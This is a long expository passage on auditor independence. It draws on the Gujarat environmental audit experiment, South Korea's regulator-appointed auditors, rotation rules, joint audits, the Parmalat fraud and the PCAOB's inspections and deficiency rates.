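To check the auditors' reports under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some factories still using it. The colleges found that about 56% of readings met the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85%. The auditors had therefore falsely reported roughly 29 of every 100 readings as within the limits.

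Auditors also seemed to choose numbers that would not attract attention. For particulates, a form of air pollution, 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Even very clean factories sometimes got a reading just under the limit, probably because inventing a number was cheaper than measuring one.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to about five. But suspiciously many particulate readings still fell just below the limit.

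Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm reported more pollution at factories under the new system than at factories that had hired it, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, almost entirely because wastewater was cleaner; air pollution barely changed. The reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose.

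The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so the dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11.

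### Which part of the treatment worked

The researchers could not tell how much each part of the new system contributed. Every factory in the treatment group got the whole package, and 473 factories were too few to test the parts separately.

The parts also depend on one another. Without backchecks, auditors can accept higher pay and still invent the numbers. Backchecks have less effect if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency wins business. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

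Some evidence covers individual parts of the new system. The pollution that auditors reported under it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. The researchers had not randomised the timing of the bonus, so something else might have changed then, but no similar jump occurred under the old system. Auditors whose work had recently been backchecked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too.

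These results limit the claim by Bazerman and his colleagues that objectivity is psychologically impossible for an auditor who depends on the client. Gujarat's auditors became far more honest when their incentives changed. But many of them had probably been knowingly making up readings, and financial incentives may do less to correct an auditor who sincerely believes a client's optimistic valuation.

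Auditors were also unusually easy to check in Gujarat, because a second team could measure the same chimney a few days later. There is often no such test for a manager's estimate of what a business will be worth in ten years. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the backcheckers might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution.

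### South Korea's appointed auditors

South Korea has taken the choice of auditor away from companies on a much larger scale. It overhauled its audit law in 2017 after an accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, a case described in Asia Economy's *Sharp Increase in Audit Fees After Enforcement of the External Audit Act*. Listed companies and large unlisted ones now choose their own auditor for six years, then the regulator appoints one for the next three. The law exempted companies with a clean record in official reviews over the previous six years, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Revision to the Act on External Audit of Stock Companies* (2017). *A Periodic Auditor Designation and the Role of Audit Committee* calls Korea the first country to adopt such a system.

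In Korea's reform, the regulator took over appointing auditors, but companies still paid them. A company that cannot switch audit firms has little bargaining power, and Ji's *Four Years of Accounting Reform* reported that audit fees surged after the reform. New minimum audit hours also raised costs, so appointment by the regulator explains only part of the increase. Gujarat avoided the problem by fixing the fee in advance, so auditors could not charge extra for a favourable report. Factories also could not dismiss an auditor who found pollution.

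The evidence on quality is mixed. Kim and Kim studied earnings smoothing, in which managers shift profits between years to hide fluctuations. They found that the appointment system was associated with better financial reporting, though this depended on the kind of auditor. An earlier study, *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020), concluded that appointment by the regulator might improve audits of companies that try to manage their earnings.

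Research by the Korean Accounting Association for the regulator found no clear improvement in audit quality, according to Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*. But at companies due to get an auditor appointed by the regulator, discretionary accruals (a possible sign of manipulated profits) fell from 0.016 in 2018 to zero in 2019, the year before the new auditors arrived. Auditors also tended to make more corrections that year, according to Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*.

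Companies argued that this showed the value of replacing the auditor, whoever chooses the new one. They have a point, because the companies had picked the auditors who became stricter in 2019, and those auditors knew that another firm would soon see the accounts. The prospect of a successor worked rather like a backcheck, and compulsory rotation could provide that without the regulator choosing the successor. But a company that picks the successor can look for one who won't embarrass the last auditor, so the regulator's choice may have added to the pressure on auditors to be strict.

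The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Plans to Improve Accounting Rules to Enhance Transparency and Stability* (2023) reports that by June 2023 experts generally thought the reforms had made accounts more transparent, while businesses wanted changes. Both may be right, since a reform can improve accounts and still cost too much.

### What assigned auditors know

Companies object that an assigned auditor knows less about them than one they chose, and has less reason to do a good job. According to Asia Economy's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System*, Korean companies complained that the system took time and money without guaranteeing better audits, and that the audit cycles were too short.

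The first part of the objection is stronger for a bank than for a textile plant. An engineer can sample wastewater without knowing much about the factory's history, but an auditor may need a year to understand how a bank values its loans. If the regulator replaces the auditor every three years, each auditor could spend a third of the assignment learning. Duflo and her colleagues accept this and suggest longer assignments where a client is harder to understand.

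A company could also contribute what it knows about audit firms without making the final choice. Before Korea adopted its present system, the main proposal was for each company to recommend three firms and for the regulator to pick one, according to Asia Economy. This would probably produce auditors who understand the industry, but a company could nominate three lenient firms.

Knowing the client well also has limited value if the auditor will not use that knowledge. Andersen knew Enron very well, and TÜV SÜD had studied the weakness that worried its engineers. An assigned auditor who finds fewer problems but reports most of them can be more useful than an expert who stays silent.

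The second part of the objection is harder to dismiss. An auditor with a guaranteed client and a flat fee earns more by doing less, since good work will not win it the next contract. Random assignment alone does not change this. Gujarat dealt with it by checking the auditors' work and paying more for accuracy, which Korea's appointment rule does not do by itself. The objection therefore applies mainly to systems that assign auditors without checking their work.

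### Payment by insurers and by levy

In 2002 the accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed that insurers hire auditors. A company would buy a policy that compensates shareholders for losses caused by false accounts. The insurer would choose and pay the auditor, then set the premium based on the auditor's findings. Investors would see the premium and the amount of cover, so a company with doubtful accounts would have trouble hiding the insurer's opinion of it.

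The idea is attractive because an insurer loses money when an auditor misses a fraud. On the same principle, boiler insurers have since the nineteenth century sent their own inspectors to the boilers they cover. But an insurer cares only about losses it has to pay. If a fraud costs shareholders €500 million and the policy covers €50 million, the insurer bears a tenth of the damage and will limit its spending on auditing to match. The company also chooses the insurer, so it could shop for a lenient insurer instead of a lenient auditor. Listed companies have not taken up the idea, so nobody knows how serious these problems would be.

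Under a levy, every company in an industry pays into a fund that a central body uses to hire auditors, so neither the audited company nor an insurer controls the money. The Gujarat pool worked this way, except that researchers supplied the money. A permanent version would need a levy or taxes. A company cannot punish its auditor by withholding the levy, but an industry can lobby to keep the levy too low for thorough work.

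Audits can run late when a central body sets the fees too low, as happened in English local government. Public Sector Audit Appointments chose auditors for nearly all councils, set and collected the fees, and paid the firms, so those councils could not shop for a lenient auditor. A government-commissioned review in 2020 found the fees at least 25% too low for the work required. Auditors completed only about 1% of the audits for 2022/23 by the deadline. Staff shortages and more demanding rules also contributed to the delays.

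| Arrangement | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company audit | The company | The company | Opinion shopping |
| South Korea, three years in nine | The regulator | The company | High fees and little reason to compete on quality |
| Insurance for shareholders | The insurer | The insurer, from the company's premium | The insurer ignores losses it does not cover |
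| English councils | A central body | A central body, from councils' fees | Fees too low to attract enough auditors |
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Collusion with the people doing the backchecks |

### Audit committees

Most countries have chosen a milder reform, which lets the company appoint and pay its auditor but takes those decisions away from its managers. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed American company needs an audit committee of independent directors, who may not take consulting fees from the company. The committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. Korea also gave audit committees a stronger role in appointing auditors and agreeing their fees and hours.

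The committee matters most when managers want to replace an auditor who has given them bad news. The economist Clive Lennox (2000) studied British listed companies to test whether opinion shopping works. A company in trouble may get a bad opinion from any auditor, so comparing opinions before and after a change of auditor is misleading. Lennox therefore estimated what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about keeping its auditor. He found that unfavourable opinions would have been more common, which suggests that the companies were shopping successfully.

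Independent directors seem to make it harder for a company to dismiss its auditor over an unwelcome report. Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal (2003) studied American companies whose auditors had just warned that the business might not survive. Companies whose audit committees were more independent were less likely to dismiss the auditor afterwards. This association doesn't prove that independent directors protect auditors, because well-run companies may choose both better directors and better auditors.

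Relying on an audit committee has limits. Enron's audit committee heard Andersen's warnings and did not press for changes. Directors work part-time and depend on managers for most of what they know. They also represent the company, whose current shareholders may prefer to keep bad news hidden from potential investors and lenders.

### Bans, caps and cooling-off periods

Where companies still appoint and pay their auditors, legislators have tried to limit other ties between the two. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors from selling listed clients certain services, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit and the design of financial information systems. The client's audit committee must approve any other services, such as tax work, in advance.

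The European Union bans a similar list of services for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. It caps fees for the services it still allows at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. Germany had used an option in the EU rules to allow some tax and valuation work, but stopped allowing it in 2021 after the Wirecard scandal.

Enron's payments in 2000 would have exceeded the European cap. It paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. If the audit fee had been steady, the cap would have allowed about $17.5 million of other work. The American ban would have stopped Andersen from doing Enron's internal audit. Studies have not found that consulting fees generally make audits worse, so the main reason for these rules is to prevent auditors from reviewing their own work or becoming extremely dependent on a client.

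Other rules limit how much an audit firm may depend on fees from one client. For listed companies and similar clients, the international ethics code for accountants sets a threshold of 15% of the firm's total fees. If a client's fees exceed that threshold two years in a row, an outside accountant must review the audit before the firm signs. After five years above it, the firm must normally give up the client. The EU uses the same percentage but lets the audit committee decide whether the auditor may stay for up to two more years.

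These limits protect investors who rely on small audit firms, but they would not have restricted Andersen. Enron's fees were far below 15% of the whole firm's revenue, even though Andersen's Houston office depended on them heavily. A limit for each office or partner would address that dependence better, though it could also stop a partner from specialising in one very large client.

Cooling-off rules deal with auditors who hope to work for their clients. The one-year rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers moves to chief executive and top finance jobs. The EU makes the leading partners on audits of listed companies wait two years before taking a key management post at the client. Most of the Andersen accountants who moved to Enron would probably have been free to do so under either rule, because they were too junior or had not worked on its audit.

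All these rules were written for financial auditors. They did not stop TÜV SÜD from advising Vale on liquefaction at a dam it was also certifying, and they do not apply to Boeing's authorized representatives, who work for the company full-time.

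## Rotating audit partners and audit firms

Even with bans on consulting and caps on fees, a company can keep the same auditor for decades. Rotation rules limit how long a partner or firm can audit the same company. Partner rotation replaces the individual in charge of the audit after a fixed number of years but lets the firm keep the client. Firm rotation replaces the firm itself.

Partner rotation is meant to break personal ties, such as a friendship with the finance director, a career built on one account, or a reluctance to contradict opinions the partner has signed. It does not change the firm's financial interest in the client. The new partner may also have to embarrass a colleague by reporting an old mistake. Andersen's David Duncan worked under a former head of the Enron team, so he might have had to report such a mistake to the man who made it.

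Firm rotation goes further than partner rotation because the firm can also no longer expect to keep the audit fees indefinitely. The new auditors have no earlier opinion on the accounts to defend.

### The rules in force

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit to step down after five years, and SEC rules bar them from returning to that audit for another five. American law doesn't limit how long a firm can audit the same company. Duncan took over the Enron audit in 1997, so the five-year rule would not have stopped him from signing any of his opinions.

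The European Union limits how long both audit partners and audit firms may serve listed companies, banks and insurers. Under the rule, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, a firm may serve for ten years, after which neither it nor other members of its network in the EU may audit the company for four years. A firm can't reset its tenure by merging with another. Countries may set a shorter limit, or allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids after the first ten, or up to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. A regulator can add two more years in exceptional cases.

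These options have produced 13 different systems in 30 European countries, according to Accountancy Europe (2022), which represents the profession. The CEAOB, a committee of European audit regulators, says the rule is meant to reduce the "familiarity threat", the danger that auditors become too trusting of people they know well. The 20-year option does little to reduce this danger, because the existing firm can win the bidding and stay.

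Germany had used both extensions, except for banks and insurers, according to the audit firm Mazars. Gibson Dunn's *Consequences of Wirecard Scandal* explains that a law that took effect on 1 July 2021 abolished them and cut the limit for partners to five years. Baker McKenzie's *The Impact of the FISG for Auditors in Germany* (2021) describes most of the law's rules on auditors as a direct response to Wirecard.

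| | Partner in charge | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 years | No limit |
| EU | 7 years | 10 years, or up to 20 or 24 if the country allows it |
| Germany before July 2021 | 7 years | 10 years, or up to 20 or 24 except at banks and insurers |
| Germany under the new law | 5 years | 10 years |

The change mattered most to large companies. Germany's blue-chip companies had kept their auditors for 13 years on average, and 13 of them had kept the same one for more than ten years, according to Glass Lewis' *Wirecard Accounting Scandal Prompts Germany to Act on Financial Market Integrity*. They had until 2024 to comply. But the new limit on firms would probably not have exposed Wirecard sooner, since EY had been giving it clean opinions for slightly less than ten years.

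### Parmalat's offshore subsidiary

Italy had required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s, long before the EU did. The Italian dairy group Parmalat still collapsed in December 2003, after Bank of America disowned a document showing €3.95 billion in an account at the bank.

Italian auditors served three-year terms, which a company could renew twice. Grant Thornton had been Parmalat's main auditor since 1990, so it had to hand over to another firm in 1999. Investors alleged that Parmalat and Grant Thornton's Italian firm feared a new auditor would discover the fraud, and therefore moved the fictitious transactions into Bonlat, a new Caribbean company that Grant Thornton would continue to audit. Parmalat then hired Deloitte's Italian firm. The American judge Lewis Kaplan (2009) summarised these allegations in *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation*.

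Ferrarini and Giudici (2005) report in *Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement* that two Grant Thornton partners, Maurizio Bianchi and Lorenzo Penca, allegedly came up with the plan. Both faced criminal charges in Milan when the article appeared.

A loophole in the nine-year limit meant that Grant Thornton had to stop auditing the Parmalat group but could still audit companies within it. In a group of more than 200 companies, like Parmalat, a principal auditor signs the opinion on the combined accounts and may rely on secondary auditors for some subsidiaries. According to Business Report's *Parmalat unit fires auditors Grant Thornton* (2004), Grant Thornton kept auditing several subsidiaries after 1999, including the one that supposedly held the cash.

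Deloitte could still have found the fraud by checking Grant Thornton's work. Ferrarini and Giudici thought Deloitte had clearly never asked how Grant Thornton had verified Bonlat's cash. In October 1999 a Milan court had held that a principal auditor must check a secondary auditor's procedures and have access to its papers. Ferrarini and Giudici therefore blame weak enforcement rather than lax rules. They are right about the duty to check, but the rotation rule had a gap, and Parmalat's managers set up Bonlat to exploit it.

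Deloitte was not entirely new to Parmalat either. Its corporate finance arm had reportedly valued the group's main Brazilian business in 1998, for a deal that investigators later examined. Even so, some of its local auditors seem to have taken a fresh look at the accounts. Deloitte's Luxembourg firm reportedly wrote three times that a Parmalat unit had not given it enough evidence for the value of the unit's stakes in two other units. In Brazil, a Deloitte auditor who doubted information from the Italian parent allegedly lost the assignment after Deloitte's Italian firm lobbied against him, much as Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron.

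Deloitte publicly questioned one of Parmalat's investments, worth €497 million on paper, only in the second half of 2003. By then investors were suspicious and Italy's markets regulator was pressing the auditors for answers. In December the regulator asked Grant Thornton to check the bank account, and Bank of America replied that the document was a forgery.

Italians drew opposite conclusions from the case. Lino de Vecchi, of the national accountants' council, argued in The CFO's *Whose turn next?* (2004) that Parmalat showed the value of rotation, saying that Deloitte had taken over as a new firm in June 2003. According to the court opinion, Deloitte arrived in 1999, which makes his argument much weaker because the fresh look took more than four years. But the insiders apparently worried enough about a successor to reorganise the whole fraud before it arrived. Rotation threatened them, and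 they escaped that threat because the change of auditor was incomplete.

The EU's rotation rule would not close this gap by itself, because it only bars the old firm from auditing the same listed company, bank or insurer, and an offshore subsidiary is usually none of these. A separate 2006 EU directive makes the group's auditor fully responsible for the opinion on the combined accounts and requires it to review other auditors' work.

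### The argument for a deadline

A rotation deadline reduces the future profit that an auditor protects by staying silent. In the earlier example, a client brings a firm $10.4 million in profit a year, and the firm would lose $1 billion if exposed. If the firm has one year left before compulsory rotation, only $10.4 million is at stake, and silence pays only if the chance of exposure is below about 1%. With nine years left, $93.6 million is at stake and the threshold is over 9%. The deadline therefore does little to deter a newly appointed firm from staying silent, but its effect grows as rotation approaches.

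Rotation also makes it more likely that a bad audit will be exposed. A new auditor must check the opening balances, which are last year's closing figures, and has no reason to protect the firm that approved them. The old auditor knows this and may clean up the accounts before it leaves. Korean auditors became stricter in the year before regulator-appointed firms replaced them, which fits this explanation.

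However, a firm that loses an audit can still hope to sell the client other services. Indian law limits individual auditors to five years with a client and firms to ten. A bill introduced in 2026 would also bar the outgoing auditor from selling the client non-audit services for three years. An unnamed official at one of the four biggest firms objected that large firms often rely on future advisory revenue from their audit clients, according to Financial Express' *Govt plans to restrict auditors from offering non-audit services*. That reliance is also a reason an auditor at the end of its term might still want to please the client.

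### The argument against

A new audit firm needs time to learn the business, as Korea's appointed auditors do, so a dishonest manager could more easily hide a fraud started soon after the handover. The learning also costs money, because the auditor has to spend time on it and the company's staff have to explain everything again.

Effort could also fall near the end of a term. A firm that can't win another renewal has less reason to assign its best people to the client and might move them to one it hopes to keep. This incentive works against the fear of a successor, and only evidence can show which is stronger.

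Compulsory rotation can also hide a company's search for a more lenient auditor. Investors ask why when a company without a rotation rule suddenly drops its auditor, but they expect the change if a rule requires one every ten years.

Rotation generally does little to prevent opinion shopping, because the company still chooses the next firm. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop environmental auditors from filing false reports, because an auditor who had to leave one factory still needed a reputation for leniency to be hired by the next.

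### Studies of tenure

Long relationships seem to make some inspectors more lenient. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories that found inspectors were more lenient towards factories they had inspected before.

American studies of company accounts point the other way. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) examined clients of the largest audit firms and found that accounts were less reliable when the auditor had served for two or three years than when it had served for four to eight. It found no decline in reliability after nine years or more. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) compared companies cited for fraud between 1990 and 2001 with companies that were not. It found that fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years, and found no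 evidence that it was more likely after long tenure.

These results seem to count against rotation, but they come from a country where companies could keep their auditors indefinitely. Troubled companies also change auditors more often, so fraud may have caused some of the short tenures rather than resulted from them.

### Studies of compulsory changes

The Italian evidence avoids part of this problem because companies there had to change firms whether or not they were in trouble. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and two colleagues (2015) found that outgoing firms charged about 7% more than normal in their final year. New firms gave a discount of about 16% in their first year, then more than recovered it through higher fees in later years. Reported profits were less reliable in the first three years after a change than later in the auditor's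 term. Zanella, in *The Dark Side of the Audit Firm Rotation Rule*, summarises the team's conclusion as higher fees with no apparent improvement in quality.

The best evidence for rotation concerns audit partners. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, used Chinese records of the corrections auditors required before companies published their accounts. Outsiders rarely see these corrections. Auditors required them more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. The increase before the handover suggests that partners are more careful when they know a successor is coming, and it contradicts the worry that they make less effort in their final year.

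The American evidence for rotating partners is weaker. Raji and colleagues describe a study that found few benefits from changing the lead partner, although companies corrected their published accounts more often in the next two years. The new partners may have been finding old errors.

Andersen's collapse forced many companies to find a new auditor at once. Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007), in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, compared former clients that followed their Andersen team to its new firm with those that broke away completely. Breaking away brought no clear improvement in the accounts. But the companies had chosen whether to follow their team, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

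The evidence supports changing partners more than changing firms, since partner rotation keeps most of the firm's knowledge and costs less. These studies may underestimate the value of firm rotation, since they can't count the frauds that managers never attempted because a new firm was due. Still, they make it hard to claim that firm rotation reliably improves ordinary audits.

### The abandoned American proposal

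Congress considered firm rotation after Enron but asked its research arm, the General Accounting Office, to study it first. The office reported in 2003 that large audit firms expected a change of auditor to raise the cost of the first year's audit by more than 20%. Those firms stood to lose clients, though the Italian research also found that rotation was costly. The office recommended waiting to see how the other reforms worked.

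The PCAOB revived the idea of mandatory firm rotation in August 2011, asking for comments on limiting a firm's time with a client to ten years or some other period. It received more than 600 letters, most of them opposed. Companies and audit firms complained about the cost and the loss of experience, and said audit committees should decide when to change auditors. Opponents also pointed out that nobody had shown that long tenure caused bad audits.

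Political opposition helped end the proposal. In 2012 Congress exempted recently listed companies from any future rotation requirement. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the PCAOB from imposing one on any company. That bill never became law, but early in 2014 the PCAOB's chairman, James Doty, said the board was no longer pursuing the proposal. Its opponents had a financial interest in defeating it, but they were right that there was little evidence for it.

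### Running out of successors

Rotation requires a suitable successor. Suppose only four firms are large enough to audit a particular international bank, and Firm A, the current auditor, has served the maximum term. Only Firm D could replace it, because Firm B designed the bank's accounting software and Firm C values some of the bank's loans, so each would have to audit its own work.

Firm D can then charge more, since the bank has nobody else to ask. EU rules normally require an audit committee to put forward at least two candidates when a company changes auditors, so the bank would have to end its consulting work with B or C well in advance. Scarcity helps investors in one way, since a bank with no alternative can't easily threaten to replace D, but it also means D can keep the job without doing good work.

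This may not be rare. If each of the three other firms independently has an even chance of having a disqualifying contract, half of such companies would have at most one possible successor (37.5% would have exactly one and 12.5% would have none).

Penalties can further reduce the choice of auditors. According to Bloomberg Tax's *How the Wirecard Case Has Impacted the German Audit Market*, EY still audited 12 of Germany's 40 leading listed companies when it faced a two-year ban on new listed clients, and the ban threatened to make the market more concentrated. Germany was forcing its largest companies to look for new auditors while restricting one of the few firms able to audit them. Two mid-sized firms had won audits of leading companies, which could ease the shortage if others follow. The problem would be worse in a field with only a handful of capable assessors, such as AI evaluation.

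When there are few audit firms, they also repeatedly take over one another's clients. Deloitte replaced Grant Thornton at Parmalat in 1999. At Cirio, another Italian food group that later failed, Deloitte audited the accounts for 2001, and Grant Thornton's Bianchi was in charge by early 2002, according to Ferrarini and Giudici. A firm that expects a rival to take over its clients has some reason to be lenient about that rival's past mistakes. Nobody has shown that this happened between Deloitte and Grant Thornton, but such leniency would weaken the case that a new auditor is free to criticize the previous one.

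### Joint audits

France has long required companies that publish group accounts to appoint two audit firms. The firms divide the audit, review each other's work and sign a single opinion. Some other countries require joint audits only for certain types of company. According to Accountancy Europe, Bulgaria requires them for banks, insurers and pension funds, and Croatia for very large public-interest companies.

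A joint audit offers some of the benefits of rotation without the sudden loss of knowledge. The two firms review each other's work every year, and the company can replace one while the other stays. Parmalat also had two audit firms after 1999, but each audited its own part of the group. If Deloitte had reviewed Grant Thornton's file on Bonlat, as a French joint auditor should, it would have had to ask what supported the bank balance.

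However, two firms cost more than one, and each may leave the hard questions to the other. If one is much larger, the smaller may defer to it. A company can also play them off against each other by favouring whichever is more accommodating.

*Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) studied French listed companies, all of which had two auditors. Companies audited by two of the four biggest firms were the least likely to show signs of inflated profits, and those audited by none of the four were the most likely. The study can't show that two auditors are better than one, because it had no companies with a single auditor. Denmark allows a better comparison, since it stopped requiring joint audits in 2005. *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) found some evidence that joint audits had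 cost more and no clear evidence that they had produced better accounts.

Joint audits also need more firms. The bank with only Firm D available could have one only if a mid-sized firm took part of the work. Some supporters want joint audits because they give smaller firms experience with large clients, which those firms may eventually be able to audit alone.

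## Public oversight and legal liability of auditors

Rules on appointment, payment and rotation change an auditor's incentives, but they don't show whether a particular audit was any good. In Gujarat, the researchers checked this by sending engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements. Audit oversight bodies provide a weaker check on company audits, with inspectors who read the auditor's files and can punish bad work. Clients, and sometimes investors, can also sue an auditor for their losses. In the earlier inequality, where silence is profitable if V > p × L, inspections mainly raise p, the chance of exposure, while fines and lawsuits raise L, the auditor's loss if exposed.

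### How the PCAOB works

Until 2002 American audit firms largely policed themselves, and the biggest ones reviewed each other. A month after Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte completed a review that found Andersen's quality controls adequate. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation with five board members. Exactly two of them must be certified accountants, so that the profession cannot hold a majority.

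A firm must register with the PCAOB before it may audit a company listed in the United States. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and firms with fewer at least once every three years. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes a review of 64 Deloitte audits. Inspectors picked 48 because the company or the audit seemed risky and 12 at random. A special team chose the other four to study current topics, such as audit work that firms send to offshore service centres. Inspectors read only part of each file, usually the hardest part.

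The most serious kind of deficiency is signing an audit opinion without enough good evidence to support it. Inspectors found this in three of the 64 audits. In one, Deloitte tested no controls over the prices that a consumer goods company used to record some of its sales, and one of Deloitte's samples of sales was too small. This doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong, and inspectors usually can't tell whether they were, because they see the auditor's papers and the company's public statements but have no direct access to its managers or books. An inspector reading EY's Wirecard files might have noticed that nobody had written to the bank in Singapore, but could not have written to it as part of the inspection.

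When the PCAOB reports a deficient audit, it refers to the client by a label such as "Issuer A", so the client's shareholders don't learn from the report that their auditor fell short. The law also keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control system secret for 12 months, and the PCAOB publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problem in that time.

The PCAOB can punish violations by censuring or fining a firm or an accountant, barring individuals from work on listed-company audits, or revoking a firm's registration. Congress originally capped fines for intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent violations at $15 million for a firm and $750,000 for a person, and the limits rise with inflation. Hearings normally stay secret until the case is over, so a firm can keep signing audit opinions for years while it contests the charges.

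Public companies and stockbrokers fund the PCAOB through compulsory fees, as Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* explains. An audit firm therefore can't punish the PCAOB by withholding money, but the SEC could, because it approves the budget. The SEC also appoints the board members, approves their rules and hears appeals against their decisions. Since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, it has been able to dismiss members without showing misconduct.

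### What deficiency rates can show

Newspapers and audit committees quote the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency more than any other figure. That share fell sharply at all six of the largest firms between 2023 and 2025, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
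| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms do worse on average. The PCAOB found problems in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024 and in about half of the inspected audits by eight mid-sized firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Among audits of stockbrokers, the rate was 66% in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

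Inspectors deliberately look for problem audits, so none of these figures is the share of all audits that are deficient. Suppose a firm has 1,000 clients, and that 30% of audits are deficient among its 100 risky clients and 5% among the other 900. In total, 75 audits are deficient, or 7.5%. If inspectors choose 48 risky clients and draw another 12 at random from the whole list of 1,000, they should expect to find about 15 deficient audits, or roughly 25%. Suppose that the next year they choose 30 risky clients and draw 30 from the whole list. They should then expect about nine deficient audits among the risky clients and two among the random ones, so the rate falls below 20% even though the firm has not changed.

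A change in this mix doesn't explain the improvement, at least at Deloitte, where the inspectors also chose 48 audits based on risk and 12 at random in 2024. But they could have chosen less difficult companies within the risky group, and the PCAOB warns against comparing years or firms.

The randomly selected audits better represent ordinary audits. Inspectors found no serious deficiencies in the 24 they picked at random from Deloitte's work in 2024 and 2025. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If one in ten of Deloitte's ordinary audits had such a deficiency, inspectors would still have about an 8% chance of finding none in 24.

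The fall to 8% at the four biggest firms was too large to be luck, but it could reflect better audits or softer inspections. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) is sceptical, because the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. Firms can secretly challenge a draft report before the board, then secretly ask the SEC to review the final one. The board dated the four reports up to nine weeks apart, whereas it had dated all of the previous year's on the same day, and the article suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings.

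That remains speculation, as the author admits, and two facts count against it. PCAOB staff saw improvement in their preliminary 2025 results before the new board members arrived. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* also puts the combined rate at 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022, so 8% looks less strange over a longer period. But these swings make the rates harder to trust, because it seems unlikely that the biggest firms' work became twice as bad in two years and then three times as good in the next three. Some of the rise and some of the fall probably came from changes in how they were inspected.

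### The PCAOB since 2025

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to abolish the PCAOB. Their draft bill would have ended its fees and moved its duties to the SEC, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Chair ‘Deeply Troubled’ By GOP’s Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator*. The House passed the plan as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it from the bill.

The SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board anyway. PCAOB chair Erica Williams left in July 2025 at the SEC's request, and early in 2026 the SEC replaced every board member except George Botic. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor who held several senior posts there (JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). He has said that his four decades in auditing help him understand the pressures auditors face, but he also now oversees inspections of his former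 firm. Nobody has shown that this affected EY's inspection results, and outsiders don't know which board members took part in deciding them.

The PCAOB's 2026 budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million, and the SEC cut the chairman's salary by 52% and other board members' by 42% (Accounting Today's *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB*). The board planned to cut 47 posts during the year, leaving 817 (Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*). These cuts are moderate, but in May the Financial Times reported that the PCAOB was considering deep reductions in the staff who inspect audit firms, as summarised in Going Concern's *Friday Footnotes* (2026).

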